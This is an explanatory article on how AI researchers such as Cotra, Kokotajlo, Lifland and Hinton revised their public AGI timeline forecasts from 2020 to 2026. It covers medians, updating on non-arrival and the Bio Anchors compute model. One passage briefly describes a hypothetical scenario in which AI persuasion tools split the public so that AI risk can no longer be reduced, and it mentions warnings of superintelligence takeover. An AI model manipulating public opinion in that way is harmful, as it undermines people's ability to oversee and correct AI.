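# How individual researchers revised their public AGI timeline estimates, 2020–2026

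## What a personal AGI forecast states and what counts as revising it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across cognitive work. Many AI researchers and forecasters have published timeline estimates, which give either a date for AGI's arrival or probabilities spread over a range of dates. Because these estimates are public and most have a publication date, anyone can check who changed theirs, when, and by how much.

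In 2022, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had built a detailed model of AGI timelines in 2020, moved her median date from about 2050 to about 2040. (The median date is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived.) Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, has kept to 2028 since about 2009. We can't safely conclude from this that Cotra follows the evidence more closely or that Legg is steadier, because they were forecasting different milestones, and keeping the same date as years pass is not the same as leaving a forecast unchanged.

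### The parts of a forecast

A forecast date means little unless the forecast also says which milestone it refers to. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg gives even odds that "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, will arrive by 2028. He expects "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories, three to six years after that. A reporter could take either date from the same interview and call it Legg's AGI date.

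Even a careful definition of AGI leaves some ambiguity. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can see plainly from the valley but, once inside, cannot agree on when they entered. Ord thinks the term is still useful for planning, but less so as AGI gets close. Some forecasters have responded by choosing narrower milestones. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines one of these, the Automated Coder, as reached when the leading AI company, if forced to choose, would give up its human software engineers rather than its use of AI for coding.

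A forecast date summarizes a probability distribution, whether or not the forecaster publishes it, and that distribution can change while the headline year stays the same. Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009) reported that Legg expected human-level AI around 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval from 2018 to 2036. In 2011 Legg gave 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. Both forecasts include 2028, but the later range ends fourteen years later, even though it covers only 80% of the probability instead of 90%.

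Many forecasts are also conditional. Legg assumed that "nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Suppose someone gives AGI a 50% chance by 2030 if nobody slows development down, and also thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out AGI by 2030. Their overall chance of AGI by 2030 is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. Allowing for a slowdown, their median is later than 2030, so they could honestly give either date when asked when they expect AGI.

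### Mode, median and mean

The last part of a forecast is the single figure that people quote from it. Most forecasters' distributions are skewed to the right, with a peak in the next few years and then a long tail, because AGI cannot arrive in the past but could take a very long time. Here is an invented example of a forecast made at the end of 2026.

| Year of arrival | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
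|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 30% | 30% |
| 2029 | 15% | 45% |
| 2030 | 15% | 60% |
| 2035 | 20% | 80% |
| 2050 | 20% | 100% |

The mode, or most likely year, is 2028. The median, the year when the running total of probability passes 50%, is 2030. The mean, which weights each year by its probability, is 2034. All three describe the same opinion on the same day. Moving the final 20% from 2050 to 2080 raises the mean to 2040 but leaves the mode and median unchanged. If the forecaster gives any probability to "never", the mean is undefined. That is a good reason to prefer the median, as most forecasters do.

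Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025. He has published his full probability distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI). According to Forethought, the distribution peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord remarks that most people hear "four years" as "between three and five years", a much narrower range than Kokotajlo means.

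Forecasts based on computer models add more numbers that can be confused. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, distinguishes the median of many simulated runs from the date the model gives when every input is set to its median. The two can differ significantly, and neither is necessarily what the modeller believes. The group calls the modeller's final view, after adjusting the output by judgment, an all-things-considered forecast. In January 2026 Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027 with Kokotajlo, put his all-things-considered median for the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than the model's output, and his median for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier than the model's.

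### What passing time does to a date

Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year if it has not arrived already. The chance that it has not arrived after *n* years is then 0.95ⁿ. This falls to one half when *n* = ln 0.5 / ln 0.95, so the forecaster's median date is about 13.5 years away.

If five years pass without AGI and the forecaster learns nothing else relevant, the chance per year is still 5%. The median is therefore still 13.5 years away, but its calendar date is five years later. The chance of arrival by the original year ten has dropped from 1 − 0.95¹⁰, about 40%, to 1 − 0.95⁵, about 23%, because only five of the ten years are left. Both changes are examples of updating on non-arrival, which is the change in a forecast that follows only from time passing without the milestone.

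A run of published medians can drift later without anyone having reasoned badly, because only people who are still waiting for AGI publish a new median. This may seem to conflict with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument that a good Bayesian, someone who revises beliefs by the rules of probability, should not be able to predict the pattern of their own updates, since our forecaster could have predicted the slip on day one. But the forecaster also had to allow for AGI arriving early. At the start, there is a 23% chance that AGI comes within five years, which would raise the probability of "AGI by year ten" to 100%, and a 77% chance that it does not, which would lower that probability to 23%. The weighted average is 40%, the same as the forecaster's starting probability.

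How far a date should slip depends on the shape of the distribution. The clearest treatment is older than the AGI debate. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, imagine a tourist at a bus stop at 11:30 p.m. There is a 60% chance that the bus is still running, and if it is, it is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute intervals before midnight. Write *L* for the starting probability, *n* for the number of intervals and *i* for the number that have gone by empty. Bayes' rule then gives

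- chance that the bus comes at all: *L*(*n* − *i*) / (*n* − *iL*)
- chance that it comes in the next interval: *L* / (*n* − *iL*)

At the start, the tourist puts the chance that a bus will come at all at 60% and the chance that it will come in the next five minutes at 10%. After fifteen minutes without a bus, these are 43% and 14%, and when only five minutes remain in which it could come, both are 20%. As the wait goes on, the tourist is right to think a bus is less likely to come at all but more likely to come in the next five minutes. A forecaster can likewise become less sure that current methods will ever produce AGI, while giving it a higher chance of arriving in the next year than they gave a year earlier.

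The median slips less when the forecaster is certain that AGI will arrive. A forecaster who is sure it will come within ten years, with every moment equally likely, starts with a median five years away. After five years without AGI, the median is two and a half years away, so its calendar date has moved by two and a half years. A long tail makes the median slip more. In the table above, if 2028 ends without AGI, the 30% attached to that year disappears and the rest scales up, which leaves a 43% chance by 2030 and a median of 2035. Two years without AGI have moved the date by five years. The jump is that big partly because the example lumps probability into a few years. In general, the median slips by less than a year per year if the chance of AGI arriving in a given year, assuming it hasn't arrived already, rises over time, and by more if that chance falls.

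A forecast with a long tail can also become less certain as new data arrives. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data would narrow its uncertainty about when the Automated Coder would arrive. The project replied that it would on average, but that if progress looked slow, the forecasters might end up less confident because the probability would be spread over more years.

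A forecaster who names the same year for a decade is still updating the forecast. Either the distribution put most of its probability close to that year from the start, or evidence of faster progress than expected has roughly offset the way each passing year without AGI pushes the estimate later.

### Four things the press reports as a changed timeline

Forecasters sometimes change their dates because of new evidence. Lifland and colleagues moved theirs earlier in November 2026 after METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. The forecasters estimated that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, they had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%, even in their most aggressive model-based distribution.

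Evidence can also consist of something failing to happen, which is easy to confuse with time passing. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) says he had seen reasonably good arguments for very fast progress that year, such that by August AI systems might complete, half the time, software tasks that take a person eight hours. The length of tasks they could complete did grow faster than before, doubling about every 135 days compared with 185 in 2024, but it did not reach eight hours by August. Because Greenblatt had a reason to expect that result by then, he learned more from its absence than he would have from the passing of eight months alone.

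Journalists rarely say in a headline that a forecast changed only because time passed. If a forecaster's median moves from 2029 to 2030 over a year in which they report no surprises, the whole change may be because AGI did not arrive during that year. The headline "expert delays AGI" is then misleading, because the forecaster may not have changed their view of how hard the problem is.

A forecast date can change without any change of view if the forecaster redefines the milestone or the conditions attached to it. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead admitted in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had never been clear about whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Their supplementary materials implied that the dates did, while some of the forecasters were explicitly assuming the opposite. From then on, all their dates were conditional on progress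 going "as fast as is technically feasible". Comparisons with their earlier dates have to account for this change.

The fourth source of confusion, which has produced the worst reporting, is quoting a different statistic from the same distribution. When the AI Futures Project released a new model around the end of 2025, the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror all compared the group's old mode with the new model's output at median inputs. The same kind of comparison in the table above would show a two-year delay even if the forecaster had changed nothing. The four outlets also mistook the default setting on the group's website for Kokotajlo's view when it used Lifland's inputs, so part of the reported shift was the difference between the two researchers' forecasts.

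The title *AI 2027* added to the confusion about Kokotajlo's median. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of an AI safety podcast, Lifland explained that the scenario's overall pace was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing, but that median was already 2028 by publication. As late as October 2026, Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, wrote that Kokotajlo had revised his median in January from 2027 to 2034. Kokotajlo's own record gives a median of 2028 in April 2025 and December 2030 in January 2026, a change of about two and a half years rather than seven.

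### What counts as a documented revision

Documenting a revision requires two dated statements by the same person about comparable milestones. Kokotajlo gave a clear example in February 2025, when he wrote that his median for AGI was now 2028, up from 2027, where it had been since 2022, and explained why. Two dated statements can also show that a forecast did not change. Ord put his median for transformative AI at 2038 in March 2026, and gave the same year for the same milestone when Robert Wiblin interviewed him that August. Transformative AI is AI with an effect on the world as large as that of the industrial revolution, though Ord's own test is whether it could take over the world and double the rate of scientific progress.

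Older entries are often less reliable. The AI Futures Project lists Kokotajlo's 2018 median as 2070, but he recorded only a 30% chance by 2040, and 2070 is the group's guess at the median this implied. Its November 2020 entry comes from a remark about a "point of no return", and its November 2023 entry from a question about automating 99% of remote jobs, neither of which is quite AGI. Such mismatches are far too small to explain the drop from 2070 to the late 2020s, but a smaller change may not reflect a change of mind. The group plots a bare "2030" as the middle of 2030, so rounding could account for most of Kokotajlo's move from "around 2030" in November 2025 to December 2030 two months later.

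## Revising a compute model: Cotra's median moves from 2050 to 2040

In September 2020, Ajeya Cotra posted a long draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, usually called Bio Anchors. She worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know how urgently to fund work on AI risk. She calculated her forecast in a spreadsheet, so when she revised her median two years later, she could list which parts of her reasoning had changed.

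Cotra forecast when transformative AI would arrive. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, she defined it as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles about every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. She made the forecast indirectly, by estimating when someone could afford to train a single AI model that would have this effect if many copies of it were at work.

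### How the 2020 model works

The calculation starts with the human brain, which has about 10¹⁵ synapses (connections between neurons), each firing roughly once a second. If one firing counts as about one FLOP (a floating-point operation, or one step of arithmetic), the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Cotra guessed that a transformative model built with 2020 methods would need ten times as much. Human-made devices tend to be around a hundred times less efficient than their natural counterparts, such as cameras compared with eyes, but the model would not have to do everything a brain does.

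That is the compute needed to run the model, and training it takes far more. Cotra's central estimate for training was 10³⁰ FLOP multiplied by what she called the effective horizon length, in seconds. This is how long the model has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. A language model predicting the next word gets feedback almost at once, while a model playing StarCraft may not get it until the game ends ten minutes later. Nobody knew what horizon a transformative model would need, so Cotra used three ranges. She added three other estimates that do not depend on scaling up a typical neural network to the size of a brain.

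| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like computation, but only as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
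| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The last 10% covers the possibility that none of these would be enough. The medians come from a 2022 explainer by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, and the weights come from *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by the blogger Scott Alexander. Epoch AI's explainer has the short-horizon and long-horizon weights the other way round. For comparison, OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. The medium-horizon figure is a hundred billion times larger.

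People argued most about the weights. Cotra told Filan that she had given less weight to any estimate implying that transformative AI was already cheap to build, because somebody would have built it. People who expected AGI within about five years complained that this nearly ruled out their view in advance, and she partly agreed.

Cotra then estimated when someone could afford the required computation. She assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and that the price would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years. The largest training budget would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. Comparing the computation required with what the budget could buy each year gave an 8% chance that a transformative model would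 be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052.

The model estimated when the AI would become affordable, but the AI could be built earlier or later than that. New regulation or a shortage of training data could delay it, and researchers could find a cheaper way to build it. Cotra judged that these possibilities roughly cancelled out and rounded her median to 2050. She considered medians anywhere from 2040 to 2080 plausible.

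### One calculation, and what moves it

A simplified version of Cotra's model starts with the medium-horizon requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which sits in the middle of her weights, with 35% below it and 35% above. At 2020 prices the training run costs $3 × 10¹⁷. By 2025 cheaper hardware has cut this fourfold, and better algorithms, which halve the requirement every two and a half years, have cut it fourfold again, leaving about $1.9 × 10¹⁶. The budget in 2025 is $10⁹, which is too small by a factor of 19 million, or about 24.2 doublings. Each year hardware closes 0.4 of a doubling, algorithms 0.4 and spending 0.5, for a total of 1.3. Dividing 24.2 by 1.3 gives 18.6 years, so the training run becomes affordable around 2044. Cotra's median is later partly because her trends flatten as they approach their ceilings.

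Here is what happens to that date when one input changes and the rest stay put.

| Changed input | Year affordable |
|---|---|
| None | 2044 |
| Training requirement ten times smaller | 2041 |
| Hardware price halves every 3.5 years instead of 2.5 | 2046 |
| Algorithms cut the requirement threefold every year | 2032 |

A tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computation moves the forecast date by only two and a half years, because it affects the starting quantity once, whereas an error in a growth rate compounds every year until available compute reaches the amount required.

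In his 2022 review, Alexander changed several inputs at once. He reweighted the anchors, cut the spending ceiling to a tenth, lowered economic growth, slowed hardware progress and sped up algorithmic progress. The median moved from 2052 to 2065, and he concluded that the changes "don't really do much". But faster algorithmic progress pushed the median earlier while nearly all the other changes pushed it later, so his test could not show how much algorithmic progress mattered on its own.

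### The 2022 figures and the reasons for them

By August 2022 Cotra had moved the whole distribution earlier.

| Probability of transformative AI | 2020 forecast | August 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | by about 2032 | by about 2026 |
| 15% | by 2036 | by 2030 |
| 35% | not given | by 2036 |
| 50% | by about 2050 | by about 2040 |
| 60% | by about 2064 | by 2050 |

Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, mostly because of further thinking rather than new observations. Her odds tripled, from 0.18 (0.15/0.85) to 0.54 (0.35/0.65). She took this to mean that her observations and thinking since 2020 were three times more likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2036 than in one where it doesn't.

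The first reason Cotra listed was that she now thought a less capable model could set off transformative change. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. Now she thought it would be enough to automate most AI research, because that would produce better AI that could automate the rest. If human researchers were ten years away from building an AI scientist, and AI developers made the field ten times faster, it would take one year instead. She still defined transformative AI by its effect on the world, and she revised her view of the capability required because of this argument, not an experiment. A reader pointed out at the time that the argument treats human labour as the main constraint on AI research. If the constraint is computing power, a tenfold increase in researchers will not make the field ten times faster.

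Her next reason, which followed from the first, was that a transformative model might not need to pick up unfamiliar skills efficiently, as a person learns a hard video game or a new kind of mathematics. In 2020 she had thought it would. Training that ability requires each example to be a whole episode of learning, so the horizon runs to hours. By 2022 she thought an AI that speeds up AI research could manage without it, because there is a great deal of code to train on and much of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the code. Much less of the reasoning behind a biology experiment is visible in the paper that reports it. She acknowledged that she had seen little evidence in those two years that efficient learning took less compute to train than she had supposed.

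She made two further changes to the model. First, she gave explicit weight to the idea that a language model scaled up to about the size of a brain would be enough. Its horizon would be about one second, compared with an average of 32 seconds for the old short-horizon anchor, so training it would take about one-thirtieth as much compute. Second, she replaced fixed trends with the expectation that profitable AI would draw more money into hardware and software research, and that AI would do some of that research.

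Cotra also corrected her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. It had been too low by three separate factors of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5, which multiply to more than nine. In the simplified calculation above, this correction moves the date about two and a half years earlier.

Only two of Cotra's reasons for an earlier date were new developments in AI. Deep learning had continued to improve with scale, but she had already given an 80% chance that scaling up 2020 methods would eventually work, so this was little new evidence. Progress on some benchmarks, including the MATH test of competition problems and the MMLU test of academic knowledge, had been notably faster than forecasters predicted. This was a surprise, but she had not been following such results closely and was unsure how much to change her estimate.

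Some of the news favored a later date. Cotra was surprised that companies had not made more commercial use of language models, such as assistants that write emails and do simple shopping, or coding tools that excited people more than OpenAI's Codex did. She had also assumed that the data needed to train a model grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8. DeepMind's Chinchilla result showed that, for the most efficient use of computation, data should grow in direct proportion to parameters. For a model 3,000 times larger than GPT-3, that means about five times (3,000⁰·²) as much data as she had assumed.

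Several readers thought the finding should have moved the date earlier, since more efficient training ought to bring AGI closer. They were right if the target is a given level of performance. But Cotra's model fixes the size of the network by analogy with the brain and then estimates how much data a network of that size should have, so a finding that favours more data increases the compute required. The later date came from the choice of anchor as much as from the discovery.

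Cotra also worried that her own motives might bias the revision. A large change would make her earlier self look unreasonable, which tempted her to revise too little. But most of her friends expected AI soon, and for two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early, which could push her to revise too much.

### Checking "10% by 2026"

The most testable number in Cotra's 2022 forecast was 10% by about 2026, which she mentioned almost in passing when she wrote that her probability now rose from 10% to 60% between about 2026 and 2050. A reader noticed that this implied 10% in roughly the first four years, only 5% in the four years to 2030, and then 20% in the six years to 2036. The dip is hard to explain, though another reader suggested that growth in computing might reach its limits before 2026. Cotra replied that 10% by 2026 did look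 a bit high and that she was tempted to move the date to 2027 or 2028.

With a few weeks of 2026 left, the economy is not doubling every two and a half years. The lower bar has not been met either. The AI Futures Project's 2026 forecasts still place the Automated Coder in the future, and the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI that Lifland and colleagues estimated in November is well below the "manyfold" acceleration Cotra described.

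This is weak evidence against her. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance had assigned 90% to that outcome, compared with 99% for one who gave it a 1% chance. The evidence therefore favours the second forecaster by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1.

Updating only on non-arrival from August 2022 to the end of 2026 would have cut Cotra's chance of arrival by 2030 from 15% to under 6% and moved her median from 2040 to about 2045. Her 2026 forecasts, which rely on the length of tasks AI can complete, point to much earlier dates because other evidence since 2022 outweighed the effect of non-arrival.

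### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the whole approach was a mistake. He argued this in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (December 2021), which Alexander's 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, quotes at length. Yudkowsky pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had used brain-based hardware estimates in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010. Moravec's hardware forecast was nearly right, but human-level AI did not arrive by 2010.

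Cotra could answer that Moravec had left out the computation needed for training, but Yudkowsky thought the more basic error was comparing the computation used by brains and computers. A brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because everyone knows that brains and chips use energy very differently. He argued that they also use computation very differently, and that the comparison looks reasonable only because we know so little about how either one turns computation into thought.

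Yudkowsky also attacked the model's treatment of algorithms. If better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three years, they made AI around fifty times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Researchers with 2006 methods could then have matched anything AI did in 2021 by using fifty times as much computing power. Yudkowsky found this absurd, because new ideas had made things possible that the 2006 methods could not have done even with that much computing power. He expected AGI to arrive by some route that the model did not describe, probably sooner than Cotra's date, although he declined to give a distribution of his own.

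The imaginary Open Philanthropy in his dialogue replies that surprises cut both ways, since the right idea might take a century to find or need even more computation. Moravec, after all, had been too early. Carl Shulman, a researcher who had advised Cotra, went further in a real reply. He argued that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude while the human effort going into AI had grown by only a few, so hardware probably explained more of the progress. In his view, researchers find the new methods once they have enough computing power to experiment with. Mark Xu, another AI researcher, added that every algorithm has a range over which extra computation helps. An old method and a new one may perform similarly at small scale, but the new one keeps improving long after the old one has stalled.

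Paul Christiano, who had helped Cotra with the report, offered data from chess. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about one-fiftieth of the actual winner's computation. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of well over 1,000. Hardware progress contributed more by this measure, but Christiano noted that software contributed more if the goal is the standard of play reached in 2015, which the old programs could hardly reach on any machine. This supports Yudkowsky more than it may seem to, because AGI, which nobody has reached, resembles the 2015 standard more than the 1995 one.

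Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, responded to the comparison with watts. He said he would take an analysis based on power consumption seriously if AI had become steadily more capable as it used more power, with insect-like abilities appearing at about an insect's consumption. Computation had shown roughly that pattern. He also claimed less for the method than its critics supposed. He had already accepted most of the specific weaknesses people had raised, while still finding the method useful, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, published before Yudkowsky's essay.

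How much the model bounds a forecast depends on who sets the inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo says he went through Cotra's spreadsheet, changed each value to what he thought more likely, and got a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky responded that if the same method can yield 2030 or 2050 according to taste, its users must be starting from an intuition and choosing inputs to match. Kokotajlo says the model changed his intuition. Both can be true, but a reader can't tell from the final date alone which happened.

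### Which inputs were wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander checked Cotra's forecasts against five years of data, drawing on a 2025 assessment by John Crox that compared them with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra had been close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. She made a modest error by not allowing for longer training runs and a large one by underestimating algorithmic progress. She had expected better algorithms to make training about 1.3 times more efficient each year, but the measured figure was 3.0.

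Cotra's inputs together implied that effective compute, or training computation adjusted for better algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year. Measured growth was 10.7-fold a year, a gap that compounds to a factor of about 230 over five years. On a logarithmic scale, roughly three quarters of the gap comes from algorithms improving faster than Cotra had assumed, and the rest from computing power growing somewhat faster.

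Cotra started from an estimate of efficiency gains that was too low, then lowered it further. Her main source, a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, had halved every 16 months. She lengthened that to two or three years, reasoning that researchers find it easier to improve on a simple, well-defined test than on a task nobody has yet achieved. Alexander says later research found the opposite, that efficiency improves much faster on hard problems, where there is more left to gain, than on easy ones such as AlexNet. Keeping the 16-month figure would still have closed less than a third of the gap, because it amounts to only about a 1.7-fold improvement a year.

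Cotra wrote in the report, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends", and told Filan that algorithmic progress was probably the weakest of her inputs apart from the anchors. She put most of her effort into the training requirement, and when Filan asked which parameters mattered most, she named the brain's computation and the horizon length. In the 2022 revision, she expected research to speed up as investment grew, but none of the reasons she listed was a new measurement of algorithmic progress, even though a reader asked whether the true doubling time was closer to one year.

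Alexander's argument about horizons is less convincing. He rules out the short-horizon anchor because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds, yet AGI has not arrived. But Cotra defines the horizon as the delay before a model gets feedback in training, and a model that learned from quick feedback may still complete long tasks. Her 2022 revision relied on that possibility. The choice of anchor matters little to Alexander's conclusion, because keeping only the middle one barely changes the date.

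Tom Davidson extended Cotra's framework in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy by adding AI's own contribution to AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model, it gave 2030. Alexander correctly remarks that this matches current opinion, but the match does not confirm the date. The model still depends on a guess about how much computation AGI requires, even though growth in computing and algorithms has been measured.

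Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was too late but has so far been wrong about why. Yudkowsky had expected either that deep learning would succeed early or that a new approach would replace it, and the first now looks more likely. Alexander sees only one notable break in the trends since 2020. It came around 2024, when companies began letting models compute for longer before answering, and he doesn't think it was the kind of upheaval Yudkowsky had in mind.

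Among the critics, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research came closest to identifying the actual fault. With two more years of data than Cotra had, he predicted that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. He also objected that her model used single values instead of ranges for inputs such as the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had let the training requirement vary over some 22 orders of magnitude but held the growth rates fixed. Her model therefore looked very uncertain, yet it gave only an 8% chance of an affordable transformative model by 2030.

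## Surprise at new models: the shortened estimates of 2020 to 2023

Most of the researchers who moved their AGI estimates earlier between 2020 and 2023 did so after seeing a language model do something they had expected to take years longer. Cotra could trace her revision to entries in a spreadsheet, but most of these researchers had nothing as explicit to revise.

### Kokotajlo and GPT-3

Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his timeline early and substantially. In 2018, on the forecasting site Metaculus, he gave a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. By early 2020 he had raised this to 40%, from which the AI Futures Project infers a median of about 2050. In November 2020 he gave roughly even odds that a "point of no return" would come by 2030. In Douthat's *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), he traced the change to GPT-3, which was when he thought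 AGI would probably come in his lifetime, "maybe in this decade or so".

The 2050 and 2030 dates refer to different events. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Kokotajlo had defined the point of no return as the time when it becomes too late to reduce the risk from AI. In one of his scenarios, AI persuasion tools cause this by dividing the public into camps too entrenched to take the risk seriously. That could happen well before AGI, so his AGI median in November 2020 may have been later than 2030.

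Besides GPT-3, he credits Cotra's model with changing his intuition that year. His dated statements don't show how much each contributed to the revision.

Moving a median by twenty years doesn't take overwhelming evidence. A constant yearly chance that adds up to 40% by 2040 gives about 23% by 2030. Leaving aside the difference between the milestones, going from 23% to 50% raises the odds from 0.29 to 1. What Kokotajlo learned in 2020, taken together, therefore had to be about 3.4 times as likely if the milestone arrives by 2030 as if it doesn't. That is close to the factor of three behind Cotra's smaller revision in 2022.

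Kokotajlo's next two estimates come from his later recollections. He recalled that his median in August 2021 was "something like 2029", and in February 2025 he said it had been 2027 since 2022. The AI Futures Project links the drop to 2027 with his joining OpenAI, which it places in early 2022 in one entry and late 2022 in another. Kokotajlo wrote that after he joined, "things have gone mostly as I expected", so surprise probably doesn't explain the drop to 2027.

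### The MATH and MMLU forecasts

In 2021 Eli Lifland, already a successful competitive forecaster, roughly shared Holden Karnofsky's view of transformative AI, giving it a bit more than a 10% chance by 2036 and a median date of 2060. He discounted earlier dates because he thought people who expect AGI soon are more likely to go into AI safety. By July 2022 his estimate was about 20% by 2036, with a median of about 2050. Between the two estimates, he and most other forecasters in a contest had badly underestimated AI's progress on two benchmarks.

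Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had created the MATH benchmark, set up the contest in August 2021 through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. These are their central forecasts for 2022 and the results.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
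|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. On MATH, the best system had scored 6.9% when the contest began, and the forecasters expected 52% in 2025. AI almost reached that score three years early. Steinhardt had thought even the progress they forecast was surprisingly fast.

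The forecasters had some excuses. A model called Minerva set the MATH record on the day of the deadline, so their forecasts would have looked much better if it had come out a day later. The prizes were small, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution they could enter. Lifland thought there was a 40% chance that this limit alone explained the MMLU miss. It could not explain the MATH miss, because he hadn't used all the width the software allowed there, and he thought Minerva's 50.3% would very likely have been above his 95th percentile anyway. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, Lifland's forecasting team, for a separate forecast without the limit. AI's 2022 score was around the 75th percentile of the team's forecast for 2026.

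Lifland identified two mistakes. After GPT-3, many more researchers turned to language models, and he had underestimated how many easy improvements they would find. He had also paid too little attention to how quickly AI had progressed on earlier language benchmarks. It had overtaken the human score on one of them, SuperGLUE, in about a year and a half.

Neither mistake was directly about AGI, but Lifland connected both to his AGI forecast through his doubts about scaling. He had been sceptical that larger versions of GPT-3 would lead to AGI, and the MATH result made him somewhat less so. He also decided to trust his scepticism a little less in general. He roughly doubled his odds for 2036 and partly credited Kokotajlo's work for the revision.

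He acknowledged that this was a crude, intuitive adjustment for how surprising a result felt, made without a clear model of which abilities were still missing. His forecast for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad moved much further, from 2047 to 2033, but models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

### Hinton and Bengio in 2023

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, so newspapers covered it when they shortened their AGI timeline estimates in the spring and summer of 2023. Neither had published an earlier calculation to compare with the new figures.

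Hinton had thought AI would take 30 to 50 years to overtake human intelligence. In May 2023 he wrote, "I now predict five to 20 years but without much confidence" (The Next Web, 2023). He had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had long believed that neural networks were inferior to the brain, but changed his mind after seeing how far AI had come in five years, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people.

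The ranges he has given since then have hardly changed. PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades* reports that in April 2025 he said 4 to 19 years, with "a good chance" of 10 years or less. That August, in CNN's *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive superintelligent AI*, he called 5 to 20 years "a reasonable bet" for AGI. In calendar years, his earlier range was 2028 to 2043, and the two from 2025 were 2029 to 2044 and 2030 to 2045.

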